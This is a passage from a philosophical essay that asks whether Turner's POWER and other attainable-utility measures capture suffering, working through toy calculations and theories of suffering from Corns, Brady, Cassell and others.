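| 10 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.9950 | 0.9901 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 0.0005 |

For large n, the loss is roughly 1/(2n), so the more things a person can do, the less her POWER falls when agony accompanies all of them.

For comparison, suppose that a person with ten activities isn't in pain, but spends thirty days under anaesthetic before she can choose anything. Turner and colleagues have a formula for forced waiting. If an agent has to pass through ℓ states without any choice,

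$$\text{POWER}(s_0,\gamma) = \left(1-\gamma^{\ell}\right)\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{D}] + \gamma^{\ell}\,\text{POWER}(s_\ell,\gamma)$$

where E[𝒟] is the average reward of a state. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the month under anaesthetic lowers her POWER from 0.952 to about 0.835. That is a loss of 0.118, more than twice the loss from a lifetime of agony that doesn't stop her from doing anything. If she spent the month awake and in agony, again with no choices, the loss would still be 0.118.

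The loss shrinks with n partly because the formula has a ceiling of 1. *Empowerment*, an earlier measure from information theory that Turner and colleagues discuss, avoids this. It captures how much an agent's actions can influence what its sensors later detect. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. If the sensors detect pain, going from 2n states to n always lowers empowerment by exactly one bit, so agony would lower it as much for a person with a rich life as for a person with a poor one.

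### Bliss costs the same

Neither formula depends on which half of the outcomes disappears. Suppose a drug puts the person in permanent bliss, so that she can still do all n activities but never again in pain. She goes from 2n outcomes to n. With ten activities, her POWER falls from 0.952 to 0.909 and her empowerment falls by one bit, exactly as they would if she were in permanent agony.

The same arithmetic applies to matters that hardly anyone cares about. If a person could do everything with or without a red hat, and someone glued the hat to her head, she would lose half of her possible outcomes. Her POWER would fall as much as if she had to live in pain for the rest of her life. Economists who measure freedom by counting options have a similar problem.

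The severity of the pain doesn't affect the loss of POWER either. Suppose that pain comes in ten levels, from none to unbearable, and that a person with ten activities can at first choose any level. She has 100 outcomes and a POWER of 100/101, or 0.990. If one level becomes permanent, she has ten outcomes and a POWER of 0.909, so she loses 0.081. The loss is the same whether she is stuck with a faint ache, unbearable pain or no pain at all. But it does depend on how finely we divide the range of feelings, and is nearly twice the 0.043 in the earlier calculation only because we used ten levels instead of two.

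A defender of POWER could accept all of this, because POWER measures control and these results are reasonable for that purpose. A person who can never again feel anything but bliss has lost some control, and someone who wanted to mourn a friend might resent that. But if POWER measures control, the fall from 0.952 to 0.909 reflects only the loss of a choice, not the pain of the remaining options.

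### Goals that give weight to pain

All these results depend on choosing goals at random in a way that treats painful and painless states alike. They also assume that a random goal's reward for gardening in pain is unrelated to its reward for gardening without pain. In real goals the two are related, since anyone who loves gardening will probably value it somewhat even when it hurts.

A more realistic goal gives each activity a value and adds a weight w if the agent is free of pain. The weight is positive if the goal favours freedom from pain and negative if it favours pain. Suppose pain doesn't affect what the agent can do. Her best activity then contributes the same value whether or not she is in pain, so we can leave it out and compare only what w contributes.

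- If she can choose whether to be in pain, she avoids it when w is positive and seeks it when w is negative. On average this is worth E[max(w, 0)].
- If she is permanently free of pain, she receives w whatever her goal is, so the average is E[w].
- If she is permanently in pain, she never receives w, so the average is 0.

Let the weight w be either +1 or −1, so that being free of pain matters as much as the difference between the worst activity and the best.

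| Goals with w = +1 | Free choice | Locked freedom from pain | Locked pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |

At even odds, being locked into either pain or freedom from pain lowers the average by 0.5, so agony and bliss are again symmetric. Unlike the loss in the earlier calculation, this one doesn't shrink as the number of activities grows, because pain is now a separate part of every goal.

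When 90 per cent of the goals favour being free of pain and 10 per cent favour pain, inescapable pain lowers average attainable utility by 0.9, and being unable to feel pain lowers it by only 0.1. This is much closer to what most people would expect. But the difference between the two locked conditions is always E[w], the average weight that the lottery gives to being free of pain, and whoever designed the lottery chose that number. If 90 per cent of the goals had favoured pain instead, the same calculation would have ranked permanent agony above permanent relief by 0.8.

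Most goals in a wide lottery might not involve feelings. Turner's Pebblehoarders care only about pebbles, so their w is 0. If only one goal in fifty gives any weight to pain, and nine tenths of those favour freedom from it, the 90 per cent row shrinks to 0.018, 0.016 and 0. Widening the lottery to include more goals that give pain no weight brings the average loss from agony closer to zero.

### Whether the measure is still goal-agnostic

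A lottery with a positive E[w] favours one goal over its opposite, which a goal-agnostic measure isn't supposed to do. Turner and colleagues assume that all states have the same reward distribution because they couldn't prove much of interest otherwise. Without that assumption, a sufficiently tailored lottery could make almost any part of the world look like something that most goals lead to. In the same way, a lottery tailored against pain will make pain bad for most goals, but only because its designer chose a lottery with that result.

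On the other hand, even odds aren't obviously neutral, because they treat agents who seek agony for its own sake as being as common as agents who want to be rid of it, and no known population is like that. Turner's test for objective impact was whether an event matters to almost any agent in the victim's position. If nearly every agent that can suffer is against its own suffering, a lottery weighted the same way is more accurate. The designer has to add only one number, which is far less than a full description of human values, and still doesn't need to know, for example, whether people prefer gardening or chess.

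How much this reply achieves depends on where the number w comes from. If the designer gets it by studying what people want, the measure contains a human value, though only one. The designer could instead appeal to an argument about the nature of suffering, such as Gularte's, but that would at best show that w is positive, not how large it is. If w were 0.01 for every goal, inescapable agony would lower the measure by 0.01, much less than a month under anaesthetic would. A designer would need to know the size of w to use the measure to decide how much protection from pain is worth.

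Another possibility is to avoid choosing a particular lottery, as a later version of the paper by Turner and colleagues does. To compare two situations, it starts from any lottery, forms all the variants that result from rearranging which states get which rewards, and counts how many variants give each situation more POWER than the other. If one situation offers a copy of everything the other offers, and perhaps more, it has more POWER in at least as many variants as the other does. Because this result doesn't depend on the starting lottery, it is useful for showing that being alive usually gives an agent more power than being switched off.

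The painless world and its painful copy get the same number of votes, even if the original lottery gave overwhelming weight to relief. This is because swapping the rewards of painful and painless states turns every variant that favours the painless world into one that favours the painful world. For example, a lottery that is 90 to 10 against pain is matched by one that is 90 to 10 in favour of it.

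A designer can still include a positive E[w] in the average, but this has little advantage over subtracting it separately. When the weight on pain is added to the value of an activity, as in these examples, the total separates into one part for the activities a person can choose and another for pain. The designer could therefore keep the original average over activities, subtract E[w] whenever someone is in pain they can't escape, and rank agony below bliss by the same amount.

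## Best possible conduct and actual conduct

A person in severe pain may have good options and fail to take them. She may be unable to concentrate long enough to find the best plan, or she may find it and not get out of bed. Whether this lowers her attainable utility depends on whether attainable utility measures the best she could do or what she will actually do.

Turner's answer about psychological trauma depends on the same choice. The victims can no longer get what they want, and they have also become worse at making red cubes and staying alive, so Turner concluded that their power has decreased. The trauma must have damaged something they need for almost any goal. Turner originally attributed this to "the delicacy of our implementation", meaning the machinery that human minds run on, but later changed the wording to refer to human psychology.

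Both wordings describe damage to the agent's mind. But a standard decision model, which contains states, actions and probabilities, does not represent impaired thinking. Optimal value is calculated on the assumption that the agent always picks the best action.

### A sad person's options

The value of a policy π, written V^π, is the expected total reward from following it. *Optimal value* is the highest value of any policy. *On-policy value* is the value of the policy the agent will actually follow. It can equal optimal value but never exceed it, and the difference is what the agent loses through her own conduct.

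A reader of Turner's series suggested some numbers for a sad person who might do one of three things.

| Action | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mope and watch Netflix | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Text an ex | 0.06 | −500 | −30 |
| Work | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4 |

The best option is worth 10, so the optimal value is 10. The on-policy value is the sum of the last column, −28.7.

Suppose the same person, when not sad, would work six times in ten, mope the other four and never text the ex. The on-policy value would then be 6.4, so sadness lowers it by 35.1. Sadness doesn't lower the optimal value, because the person can choose to work in either mood.

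The reader asked whether losing one of the options would matter much. If the remaining probabilities keep their proportions, the answer depends heavily on which of the two values is used.

| Option removed | Optimal value | On-policy value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −28.7 |
| Texting the ex | 10 | 1.4 |
| Working | 1 | −30.3 |
| Moping | 10 | −296 |

A friend who takes away the sad person's phone greatly raises that person's on-policy value but does not raise their optimal value. Cancelling Netflix does not change the optimal value, but it greatly lowers the on-policy value, because the person would then text the ex 60% of the time.

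On-policy value is harder to estimate, though. Nearly all the loss in the example comes from texting, which has only a 6 per cent chance of happening. If that chance were 1 per cent, with moping making up the difference, the on-policy value would be about −3.7. Measuring the harm suffering does to a person in this way therefore requires an accurate estimate of how likely she is to act at her worst.

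### Which value Turner meant

Turner used "attainable utility" (AU) for both values. In his dissertation, he equated it with optimal value. But in a note in *The Gears of Impact*, an earlier post in his series *Reframing Impact*, he distinguished what an agent could do from what it expects to happen. AU based on what the agent could do would be closer to optimal value, whereas "actual AU seems to be an on-policy prediction". He added that it is unclear what this means for an *embedded* agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent has to predict its own later decisions along with everything else, and Turner wrote that nobody knows how to formalise that reasoning.

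If attainable utility is on-policy value, Turner's answer about trauma is correct, because people too distressed to plan will make fewer red cubes. If it is optimal value, the answer holds only if the trauma has removed options or made them less likely to succeed.

The same note links the *feeling* of impact to temporal-difference error in reinforcement learning. This error is the difference between the old forecast and the sum of the latest reward and the new forecast. On this account, a person feels an impact when her prospects turn out better or worse than she predicted. That may describe the shock of bad news, but it doesn't describe pain very well, because chronic pain still hurts when it goes exactly as predicted and produces no error.

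### Treating distress as part of the world

Optimal value can reflect damage to a mind if the modeler includes the damage in the environment. Suppose the sad person can try to work, but half of the attempts end in moping. The best plan is then worth 5.5 instead of 10. If the person cannot even try, the best plan is worth 1.

When we model a man with a broken leg, we don't count running among the things he could do. The mathematics doesn't determine whether an inability to concentrate is a similar limit or more like a choice, such as deciding to watch Netflix, so two careful modellers could give the same sufferer different optimal values.

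Leaving all mental limits out of the environment has absurd results. In *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, a talk from 2020, TurnTrout imagined a dozen soldiers about to shoot someone. The victim's average optimal value is probably still high, because brains are not secure systems and some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate every soldier who saw it. The best plan for almost any goal starts with those twitches, even though no human could work them out. Similarly, a person in despair could get up, write a job application and post it through some series of movements, and her optimal value fully counts what she would gain by doing so.

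Turner's preferred solution was to measure how well the agent's *own* way of thinking would do. We treat a person as a procedure that turns a goal and a history of experience into a plan, and then average the results of those plans over many goals. The twitches no longer count, because they aren't "cognitively accessible". After the talk, Rob Miles asked whether someone locked in a box who can think of a way out already has the power available outside it. Turner answered that people who don't plan perfectly can be surprised, and their power can rise when someone lets them out. A therapist who points out a solution that a despairing patient had overlooked could raise the patient's power in this sense without changing her optimal value.

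Ben Pace told Turner he didn't see how to define which plans a human can find. Turner suggested limiting the agent's experience or stopping its search after a certain time, but had no clean answer. A shorter search would be a crude but reasonable model of pain that keeps interrupting someone's thoughts.

Daniel Filan doubted that agents can be separated from their goals. A system trained to play Atari games, for example, has no obvious place to insert a different goal. Turner agreed that this would matter to anyone trying to implement the measure, but thought the separation was still a useful abstraction. It may be least useful for people in despair. If part of a woman's trouble is that she can't take up any goal, asking how well she would do if she wanted red cubes assumes she can do something her despair prevents.

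### An average over goals for imperfect agents

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a later version of the paper that introduced POWER, put the idea into a formula. An appendix begins with a lottery. There is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore replace the best policy with a function, *pol*, which takes a goal and a discount factor and returns a policy. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about. For a discount factor below 1, the new measure is

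$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R(s',\gamma)\right]$$

where the average runs over goals R from the lottery and over the next states s′ to which the agent's own policy may lead. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

The function must depend on the goal. Someone who did the same things whatever her goal was would score the average reward, which is 1/2 when rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we averaged each person's present behaviour over random goals, a hard-working engineer and someone who lay on the sofa all day would therefore get the same score. To distinguish them, we have to consider what each would do if given other goals.

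Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small world that has five lasting outcomes. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the possible actions lead to each of two outcomes. On the right there are three outcomes, but two are almost impossible to find because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. For a patient agent with evenly spread rewards, the scores are as follows.

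- An agent that knows nothing about this world acts at random and scores 1/2.
- An agent that knows everything except the two rare actions gets the best of three outcomes and scores 3/4.
- An agent that knows everything gets the best of five and scores 5/6.

Imperfect knowledge also changes which situations are powerful. Ordinary POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. But an agent that can't find the rare actions has only one usable outcome on the right, so it scores 1/2 there and still scores 2/3 on the left.

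The tormented agent with ten lasting activities has an ordinary POWER of 0.909. If pain disrupts half of her choices, so that she ends up with a random activity instead of the best one, her score falls to about 0.705, halfway between 0.909 and 0.5. If pain disrupts all of them, her score is 0.5, the same as a dead agent's.

Her score can fall below a dead agent's, which is impossible for ordinary POWER under the same lottery. If distress made her choose the *worst* of the ten activities every time, she would score 1/11, or about 0.09. A tormented agent who still chooses well still scores 0.909, so a measure based on actual conduct can rank torment below death only when the torment makes people act against their own goals.

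### Human power with limited minds

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists cognitive enhancement, resources and information among the clear ways to increase an agent's power. By the same reasoning, anything that clouds a person's thinking reduces their power. Heitzig and Potham account for this in their measures of human power. They called the 2025 version "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power because it estimates how many goals people can attain given what they know, how well they think and what others do.

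The AI system in their proposal has a model of how a person would behave under each possible goal. In the 2025 version, the person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise deliberates imperfectly. A number β describes how well she deliberates. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β rises she chooses the best action more and more reliably. If exactly one of k options achieves her goal, she picks it with probability

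$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

When each option achieves a different goal, her power is log₂(kp²) bits. Squaring p favors reliability, since a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

With eight options and perfect reliability, she would have three bits. The next table shows what happens when she chooses less reliably.

| β | Chance of picking the right option | Power in bits |
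|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.125 | −3.00 |

In the bottom row she has less power than someone with a single, certain outcome, who has zero bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret such a case as nature having all the power and the person none.

Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the person's situation, which gives the AI system a reason to steer people towards situations in which they think well. They suggest estimating β from observations, and cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity. If severe pain or depression lowers β, as evidence that they impair thinking suggests, the system has a reason to relieve them. This is an advantage over optimal value, but it depends on an accurate model of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate one could lead to "wishful thinking". A system that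 assumed β was the same for everyone at all times would miss the impairment.

Even with an accurate model, the system has other ways to respond, such as simplifying the person's choices. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, which is 62 for the person in the top row and 6 for the person in the middle row. Reducing the second person's options from eight to six raises her power slightly, from 1.00 to 1.03 bits, but does nothing about her pain. A stimulant that restored her concentration but left her in agony would raise her power much more, back to 2.70 bits.

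A painkiller that causes drowsiness could count as a harm. Suppose a patient in agony still thinks clearly enough for the top row, and the drug would make her comfortable but move her to the middle row, reducing her power by 1.7 bits. A system choosing between these two conditions for her would leave her in agony unless it expected the pain to disempower her more later. Heitzig and Potham's treatment of self-harm has the same structure, with the system weighing the power a dangerous tool gives someone now against the power she may lose if she hurts herself with it.

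These results follow from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, under which a person's power depends only on how many goals she can attain and how reliably, not on which goals they are. They also mention a compromise in which the system gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are more likely to have. Relief from pain could then count for a great deal, but the measure would no longer be neutral between goals.

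Turner and colleagues' version has the same limitation, because the painful-copy proof still works when we replace the best plan with the plan a person will actually follow. Suppose she acts in the painful hall just as she would in the painless one if the rewards for pain and its absence were swapped. Her plans then earn the same rewards in both worlds, and the averages are equal. Only a difference in what she does can change the score, whatever its cause. Agony that ruins her concentration lowers her power by the same amount as a happy infatuation that ruins it to the same degree.

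Her on-policy value for her *own* goal also includes the pain itself if she cares about how she feels. Carol, who cares equally about her wall and her comfort, loses something by this measure even if the pain in her jaw never slows her down. Bill, who cares only about the wall, loses only if the pain makes him build less of it.

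## Whether suffering by its nature impairs agency

Some philosophers deny that suffering can leave a person's abilities intact. Jennifer Corns holds that people suffer if and only if something significantly disrupts their agency. On her theory, if Bill minds the pain in his jaw but still builds a metre of wall a day, he is in pain but isn't suffering, or at least not as a builder.

### Suffering as disrupted agency

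In *Pain and Suffering*, Corns (2024) sets out a deliberately undemanding idea of agency. An agent is an individual, distinct from its environment, that can use its capacities to change that environment according to norms. These norms are the standards it must meet to hold together as the kind of agent it is. A human being has many such forms of agency at once. Corns lists herself as a biped, a university employee, a mother and a Celtic fan, among other things.

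Disruption can start with the agent's capacities, the environment or social norms. Blindness takes away a capacity. A lack of drinkable water, or of other people, spoils the environment. When people change what they expect of a good mother, a woman can become unable to meet the norm even though she is no less capable than before. The disruption has to be significant for the agent as an agent, so a bumped elbow doesn't count.

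Corns also sets conditions that any theory of suffering should meet. It should accept that some suffering is never felt, as when a child suffers from the closure of a nursery, and that suffering is always bad for the sufferer in at least one respect. It should usually, but not always, count an unpleasant experience as suffering when the experience responds to something important. It should also allow that suffering can help us deal with its causes, is sometimes necessary for something valuable, and can be an essential part of something we value.

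Corns concludes from the theory that suffering is "constant and inevitable", because nobody can fully meet the norms of parent, friend and employee at the same time. She doesn't think this counts against the theory, since not all suffering matters equally.

Suffering that disrupts one form of agency needn't lower a person's attainable utility. Suppose a pianist wants to leave behind as much good music as she can. Composing full time would score 10, but she gives recitals, which score 7. She then injures her hand and turns to composing full time. By Corns's definition she suffers, because she can no longer act as a pianist. Yet her optimal value is still 10, and her on-policy value has risen from 7 to 10. Corns accepts results of this kind, writing that losing one capacity can lead others to grow and that it is sometimes very good for a person to suffer.

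An average over many goals would fall after the injury, because many goals need two good hands. Changes in norms are harder to capture this way. If a man's neighbours raise their standards of fatherhood, he may suffer in Corns's sense without losing any ability. He scores worse by the new standard than by the old one, but his score on each standard is unchanged, so the average over all possible standards stays the same.

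### Less power to act, or a threat to the person

Corns drew support from the French philosopher Paul Ricœur, who proposed to a meeting of psychiatrists in 1992, as a working hypothesis, that suffering consists in a reduction of our power to act. In that lecture, translated into English as *Suffering is Not Pain* (Ricœur, 2024), he looks for signs of the reduction in speech, action, storytelling and self-esteem. A sufferer wants to say something and can only moan. She may be at the mercy of other people. She loses track of her own life story, because suffering shrinks time to a single instant, cut off from memory and expectation. She may also stop seeing herself as someone who can prefer one thing to another for a reason.

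The damage to storytelling and self-esteem is most directly relevant to attainable utility, because planning requires being able to look ahead and to prefer some outcome. But Ricœur adds that to suffer also means to endure, and that enduring takes a minimal degree of action, so on his account a sufferer still has some agency.

In *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine*, the physician Eric Cassell (1982) defined suffering as severe distress at events that threaten "the intactness of the person". On this definition, people can suffer over a loss that hasn't happened yet. One of his cases is a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. She lost strength in the hand she worked with, but she also suffered constantly from what she expected to come. Some patients with kidney stones writhe in pain but report that they aren't suffering, because they know what the pain is. Patients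 dying of cancer can often bear the same pain without medication once they have seen that drugs would control it.

Cassell's account doesn't support the claim that sufferers have lost abilities. He points out that a patient who fears that the pain will overwhelm her is not yet overwhelmed. A patient writhing with a kidney stone can do very little, but on his account she isn't suffering. *What we mean when we talk about suffering* (2019) criticises Cassell's model as obscure and holds that suffering requires a bad feeling and an actual loss of the person's sense of self. But this loss needn't involve a loss of ability, since someone can lose all sense of who she is and still do her job competently.

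### Lovers, idlers and a man who cries at night

Brady, who defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that the sufferer minds, argues that Corns's theory counts some people as suffering who are not. A woman newly in love can't think straight, eat or sleep, and she neglects her friends and her work. She may not be succeeding as a lover either, since the other person might not know she exists. Her agency is badly disrupted, but she feels wonderful. Heroin and religious ecstasy can have the same effect. Brady also imagines that he belongs to a student drinking society that the university bans without his knowledge. The ban disrupts his agency as a member, but it is hard to believe he is suffering.

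Brady then describes someone whose suffering leaves his agency largely intact. After a relationship ends, a man cries himself to sleep every night, full of regret. Every morning he gets up at once, goes for a run, does a productive day's work and enjoys an evening with friends. Brady thinks that much of the misery of regret, loneliness and homesickness similarly comes in quiet moments, and that people often keep busy to hold it off.

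Corns could say that the woman in love does suffer, in her body and her friendships, and that the suffering is well worth it. She doesn't discuss this case in her later essay, but she allows that suffering can be good overall and that people may not feel their suffering. The lovesick man is a harder case for her. She could point to the hour in which he cries, when he would presumably be bad at chess or accounts. A goal-agnostic average would include a few goals that require that hour, so it might fall slightly. But her theory requires a *significant* disruption, not a slight one, and judged by his own goals, he loses nothing if he had no plans for the hour.

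Brady's other objection is that disrupted agency can be a terrible consequence of pain without being what makes pain bad in itself. Chronic pain also costs Britain's health service an estimated £10 billion a year. That expense is a bad effect of pain, but it doesn't explain why pain is bad in itself, which is simply that it hurts.

Düringer (2023), in *Like a Fly Against a Pane of Glass*, raises a similar doubt about all theories based on disruption. Sufferers plan and act less, but this looks like a symptom, which leaves open what is stopping them. Düringer's answer draws on the philosopher Simone Weil, for whom extreme suffering destroys a personality by taking away its hopes, plans and attachments. At that extreme, the loss of agency is part of the suffering. But Düringer grants that someone with chronic back pain can suffer and keep their personality intact, and treats the two conditions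 as points on one scale, like warm and boiling water.

### Suffering that does its job

Brady has since developed a more general argument, based on cases where suffering is a good response to something bad. As he had already said in his reply to Corns, remorse keeps a wrong in mind and can overcome the laziness or selfishness that would otherwise prevent an apology. A mere belief that one has done wrong is easier to explain away. Pain likewise protects an injured body better than the sight of the injury does. Brady argues that in these cases suffering is a way of functioning well as an agent. If suffering disrupted agency by definition, remorse could not count as suffering when it promotes agency, which is absurd.

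Corns gave part of an answer when she first proposed her theory. She argued that a person who has wronged a friend ought not to carry on undisturbed, so it can be right for remorse to disrupt that person's agency until they make amends. Similarly, hunger can disrupt a dangerously overweight person's agency in one way while benefiting their health overall. Brady replies that the benefit comes from eating less, and that a pill to remove the hunger would be welcome. He also holds that a remorseful person is exercising their agency as they should, not undergoing a fitting interruption of it.

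One episode of suffering can both promote agency and disrupt it, so Brady concludes too quickly that suffering which promotes agency does not disrupt it. A man's guilt may keep him from working for a day and also lead him to win back a friend. To refute Corns, Brady needs a case of remorse that disrupts nothing significant, but real remorse usually disrupts something.

In terms of attainable utility, remorse can raise the man's on-policy value, since without it he might never have phoned to apologise. It can't raise his optimal value if he could have apologised without remorse, because the best plan already includes the apology.

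### What a definition can settle

If Corns is right about what "suffering" means, severe suffering disrupts agency by definition, and no experiment could find an exception. Bill's pain would then not count as suffering, but it would still be bad for him, and POWER would still not reflect it. Corns's account allows for such a case, since she denies that all pain is suffering.

| Case | Suffers, for Brady | Suffers, for Cassell | Suffers, for Corns | Loses ability |
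|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, who builds as fast as ever | Yes | Only if he feels threatened | No | No |
| The woman newly in love | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The man who cries at night | Yes | Possibly | No | Hardly |
| A patient writhing with a kidney stone whose cause she knows | Yes, if she minds the pain | No | Yes | Yes |
| A student unaware that his drinking society has been banned | No | No | Yes | Yes, for a few goals |

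Corns's verdicts closely match the last column. A measure of ability would therefore detect most of what she calls suffering, including the ban on the drinking society, but it would miss Bill's case. His case still raises the question of whether severe *agony* must lower what a person can attain. The rest of this section uses "suffering" in Brady's sense, which lets us ask that question.

### From seized attention to lost ability

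If disruption is a symptom, suffering might still cause it every time. The argument for that claim has three premises.

1. Severe suffering seizes the sufferer's attention.
2. People whose attention is seized plan and act less well.
3. Planning and acting less well lowers attainable utility for most goals.

**Attention.** In *The Agony of Reason*, Matthew Fulkerson and Jonathan Cohen compare two decisions. In the first, you have a paper to finish but decide, on balance, to spend the afternoon at the beach. You still have a reason to work, but once you have decided, it no longer guides what you do. In the second, you decide equally firmly to have a vaccination that requires you to sit still for two minutes with a needle in your arm. Your reason to pull away doesn't fade after you decide, and you have to keep overriding it until the needle comes out.

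Fulkerson and Cohen conclude that suffering gives us reasons but doesn't respond to reasoning. Knowing that chilli does no damage doesn't ease the burning in the mouth. A grill of alternating bars at 20 and 40 degrees Celsius feels so hot that people can't keep a hand on it, although they can touch the bars one by one and confirm that they are safe. People with pain from damaged nerves often know that it isn't a sign of danger, but it still interferes with what they eat, what they wear and where they sit.

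These are good grounds for thinking that severe pain usually captures attention, but they don't show that all severe suffering must. Brady's definition requires the desire for relief to be active, but it can be active by entering into someone's deliberations without dominating them. The lovesick man's misery gives way to his work, and Fulkerson and Cohen agree that distraction can ease suffering. Grief may occupy the mind in a different way, since, as Düringer reports, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen observes that grieving people think mainly about the person they have lost rather than about how they feel.

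When pain or embarrassment captures someone's attention, it helps with some goals and hinders others. Fulkerson and Cohen describe a machinist who hits her thumb with a hammer, and a shy graduate student whose embarrassment drives him to concentrate on the seminar he has to lead. Pain helps the machinist look after her thumb, and embarrassment helps the student with his seminar. But the embarrassment would presumably have hindered him if he had been trying to finish a crossword.

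The vaccinated patient succeeds in sitting still, but doing so despite the pain takes effort that she may need for something else. Human self-control is limited, so the second premise is plausible for people over any length of time. But that limit is a fact about human beings, and the argument doesn't show that every possible mind would share it.

Suffering may also reduce ability in ways that don't depend on attention. Fulkerson and Cohen cite research by Young Casey and colleagues on how chronic pain develops, which found that the strongest predictors of later disability were depressive symptoms and the belief that the pain would never end. The intensity of the original suffering was a weaker predictor. If so, two people in equal pain could lose very different amounts of ability, depending on whether they expect the pain to end.

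Poor planning lowers on-policy value, but it lowers optimal value only if the modeller counts it as a limit on what the person can do. The loss also depends on the goal and on timing. An hour of agony can ruin an examination but makes little difference to a ten-year plan, and a man who only wants to sit with his dying wife needs hardly any planning.

Even a strong chain of this sort leaves exceptions. Suppose that severe suffering seizes attention in 90 per cent of cases, that this disrupts planning in 90 per cent of those, and that the disrupted planning lowers attainable utility in 90 per cent of those. All three steps then occur in 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of cases. That would support the claim that severe suffering *usually* lowers attainable utility, though the real percentages could be higher or lower.

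### Whether evolution ties suffering to ability

Another argument appeals to the origin of our feelings. Commenting on TurnTrout's post on catastrophes, Kaj Sotala suggested that many human values may be less complicated than they seem because they track attainable utility. Motivation psychologists list autonomy, competence and relatedness as basic human needs, and all three make people better able to get what they want. Boredom may be unpleasant because repeating one experience forever doesn't keep us ready for trouble. On this view, our motives help maintain our abilities, even though we don't feel that this is their purpose.

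Turner found the idea intriguing and thought that evolution selected at least some of our values because they are good rules of thumb for keeping attainable utility high. He wasn't sure whether this means the values are simple or only that the pressures that produced them are.

Neither of them drew a conclusion about suffering. But if evolution gave us bad feelings to signal losses of ability, then severe suffering should signal a large loss, and a measure of ability would reflect suffering after all.

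Pain can signal a loss of ability without causing it. Suppose a hiker breaks her ankle, and severe pain accurately signals that she can't run. If an injection removes the pain, she still can't run because the ankle is broken, and she may end up worse off if she walks on it. Compare a man whose damaged nerves hurt so much that he can't concentrate. If a drug stops the pain and he goes back to work, the pain itself was preventing him from concentrating.

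When pain only signals a loss, a measure of ability reflects the injury but not the pain. If a person's injured ankle hurts more, she suffers more, but her score stays the same unless the extra pain further reduces what she can do.

Signals can also be wrong, as the chilli and the harmless grill show, but a signal that works should leave its owner better off. Fulkerson and Cohen report that people who can't suffer physically tend to ignore bells or flashing lights meant to warn them of harm, unless the warning is strong enough to cause suffering. Even then, they mainly try to switch off the alarm. Cornered prey animals freeze and release natural painkillers at about the point where suffering stops being useful. Both findings fit the idea that suffering exists to get creatures to protect their abilities. This gives us reason to expect suffering where abilities are under threat, but it also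 suggests that suffering often preserves them. Evolution evidently didn't prevent suffering from outlasting the threat, as it does in chronic pain, where it can do great damage.

### A being that acts the same and feels worse

The strongest version of the claim is that severe suffering impairs agency in every possible mind. It fails if we can coherently describe a mind that suffers severely and keeps all its abilities.

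Suppose two women work as stonemasons and behave identically. They build the same walls, laugh at the same jokes and say they feel fine, but one is happy and the other is in agony from morning to night. Both women score the same on any goal about walls, jokes or other people's opinions, whether we use optimal or on-policy value. Their scores differ only on a goal that gives weight to their experience. The woman in agony would be a real inhabitant of the painful copy of the world described earlier.

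*Psychophysical Harmony*, by Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett, describes a more thorough mismatch. Bodily damage causes a brain state that makes you avoid the damage, and that state comes with pain. Cutter and Crummett argue that it could conceivably have come with pleasure, and the brain state behind pleasure with pain. We would then recoil from delightful experiences and inflict agony on the people we love. Evolution explains why we have a brain state that produces avoidance, but they argue that it can't explain why that state hurts, because natural selection doesn't act on the laws that connect brains to feelings. They use the fit between feelings and behaviour as evidence for God, but the example is relevant here whether or not that argument succeeds. If people like this are possible, suffering doesn't by its nature impair agency.

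William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), took the fact that harmful things generally hurt as evidence that feelings affect what we do. If feelings had no effects, an animal that enjoyed burning would pull away from the fire just as fast as one that hated it, and natural selection couldn't favour either. If James was right, the agonised stonemason would not arise in our world, because her agony would affect her behaviour in some way. But this establishes only that pain has effects, and some of those effects help the sufferer, as when pain makes someone pull a hand out of a fire.

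*Functionalists* go further and reject the thought experiments. They define a mental state by the role it plays in a mind. Pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that makes a creature attend to the damage, want relief and avoid the cause. A state that played the role of pleasure would therefore *be* pleasure. On this view, the agonised stonemason is as impossible as a four-sided triangle, and so are people with pleasure and pain swapped. The host of the Counter Apologetics podcast episode *CA108 Psychophysical Harmony, Physicalism, & God w/ Brian Cutter* counts this impossibility among the "weirder features of physicalism", the view that everything is physical. Not all physicalists are functionalists, though. One who identifies pain with activity in a particular kind of brain tissue could allow that a creature made of other materials behaves as we do but feels something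 else.

Cutter and Crummett challenge the view that pain is bad only because of its functional role by imagining a disembodied mind whose experience is exactly like that of a person under torture. The mind has no limbs to pull away and no damage to avoid, yet its experience is surely just as bad. A committed functionalist will reply that we can't really imagine such a mind, because there is no torment without the role. More examples of this kind are unlikely to convince either side.

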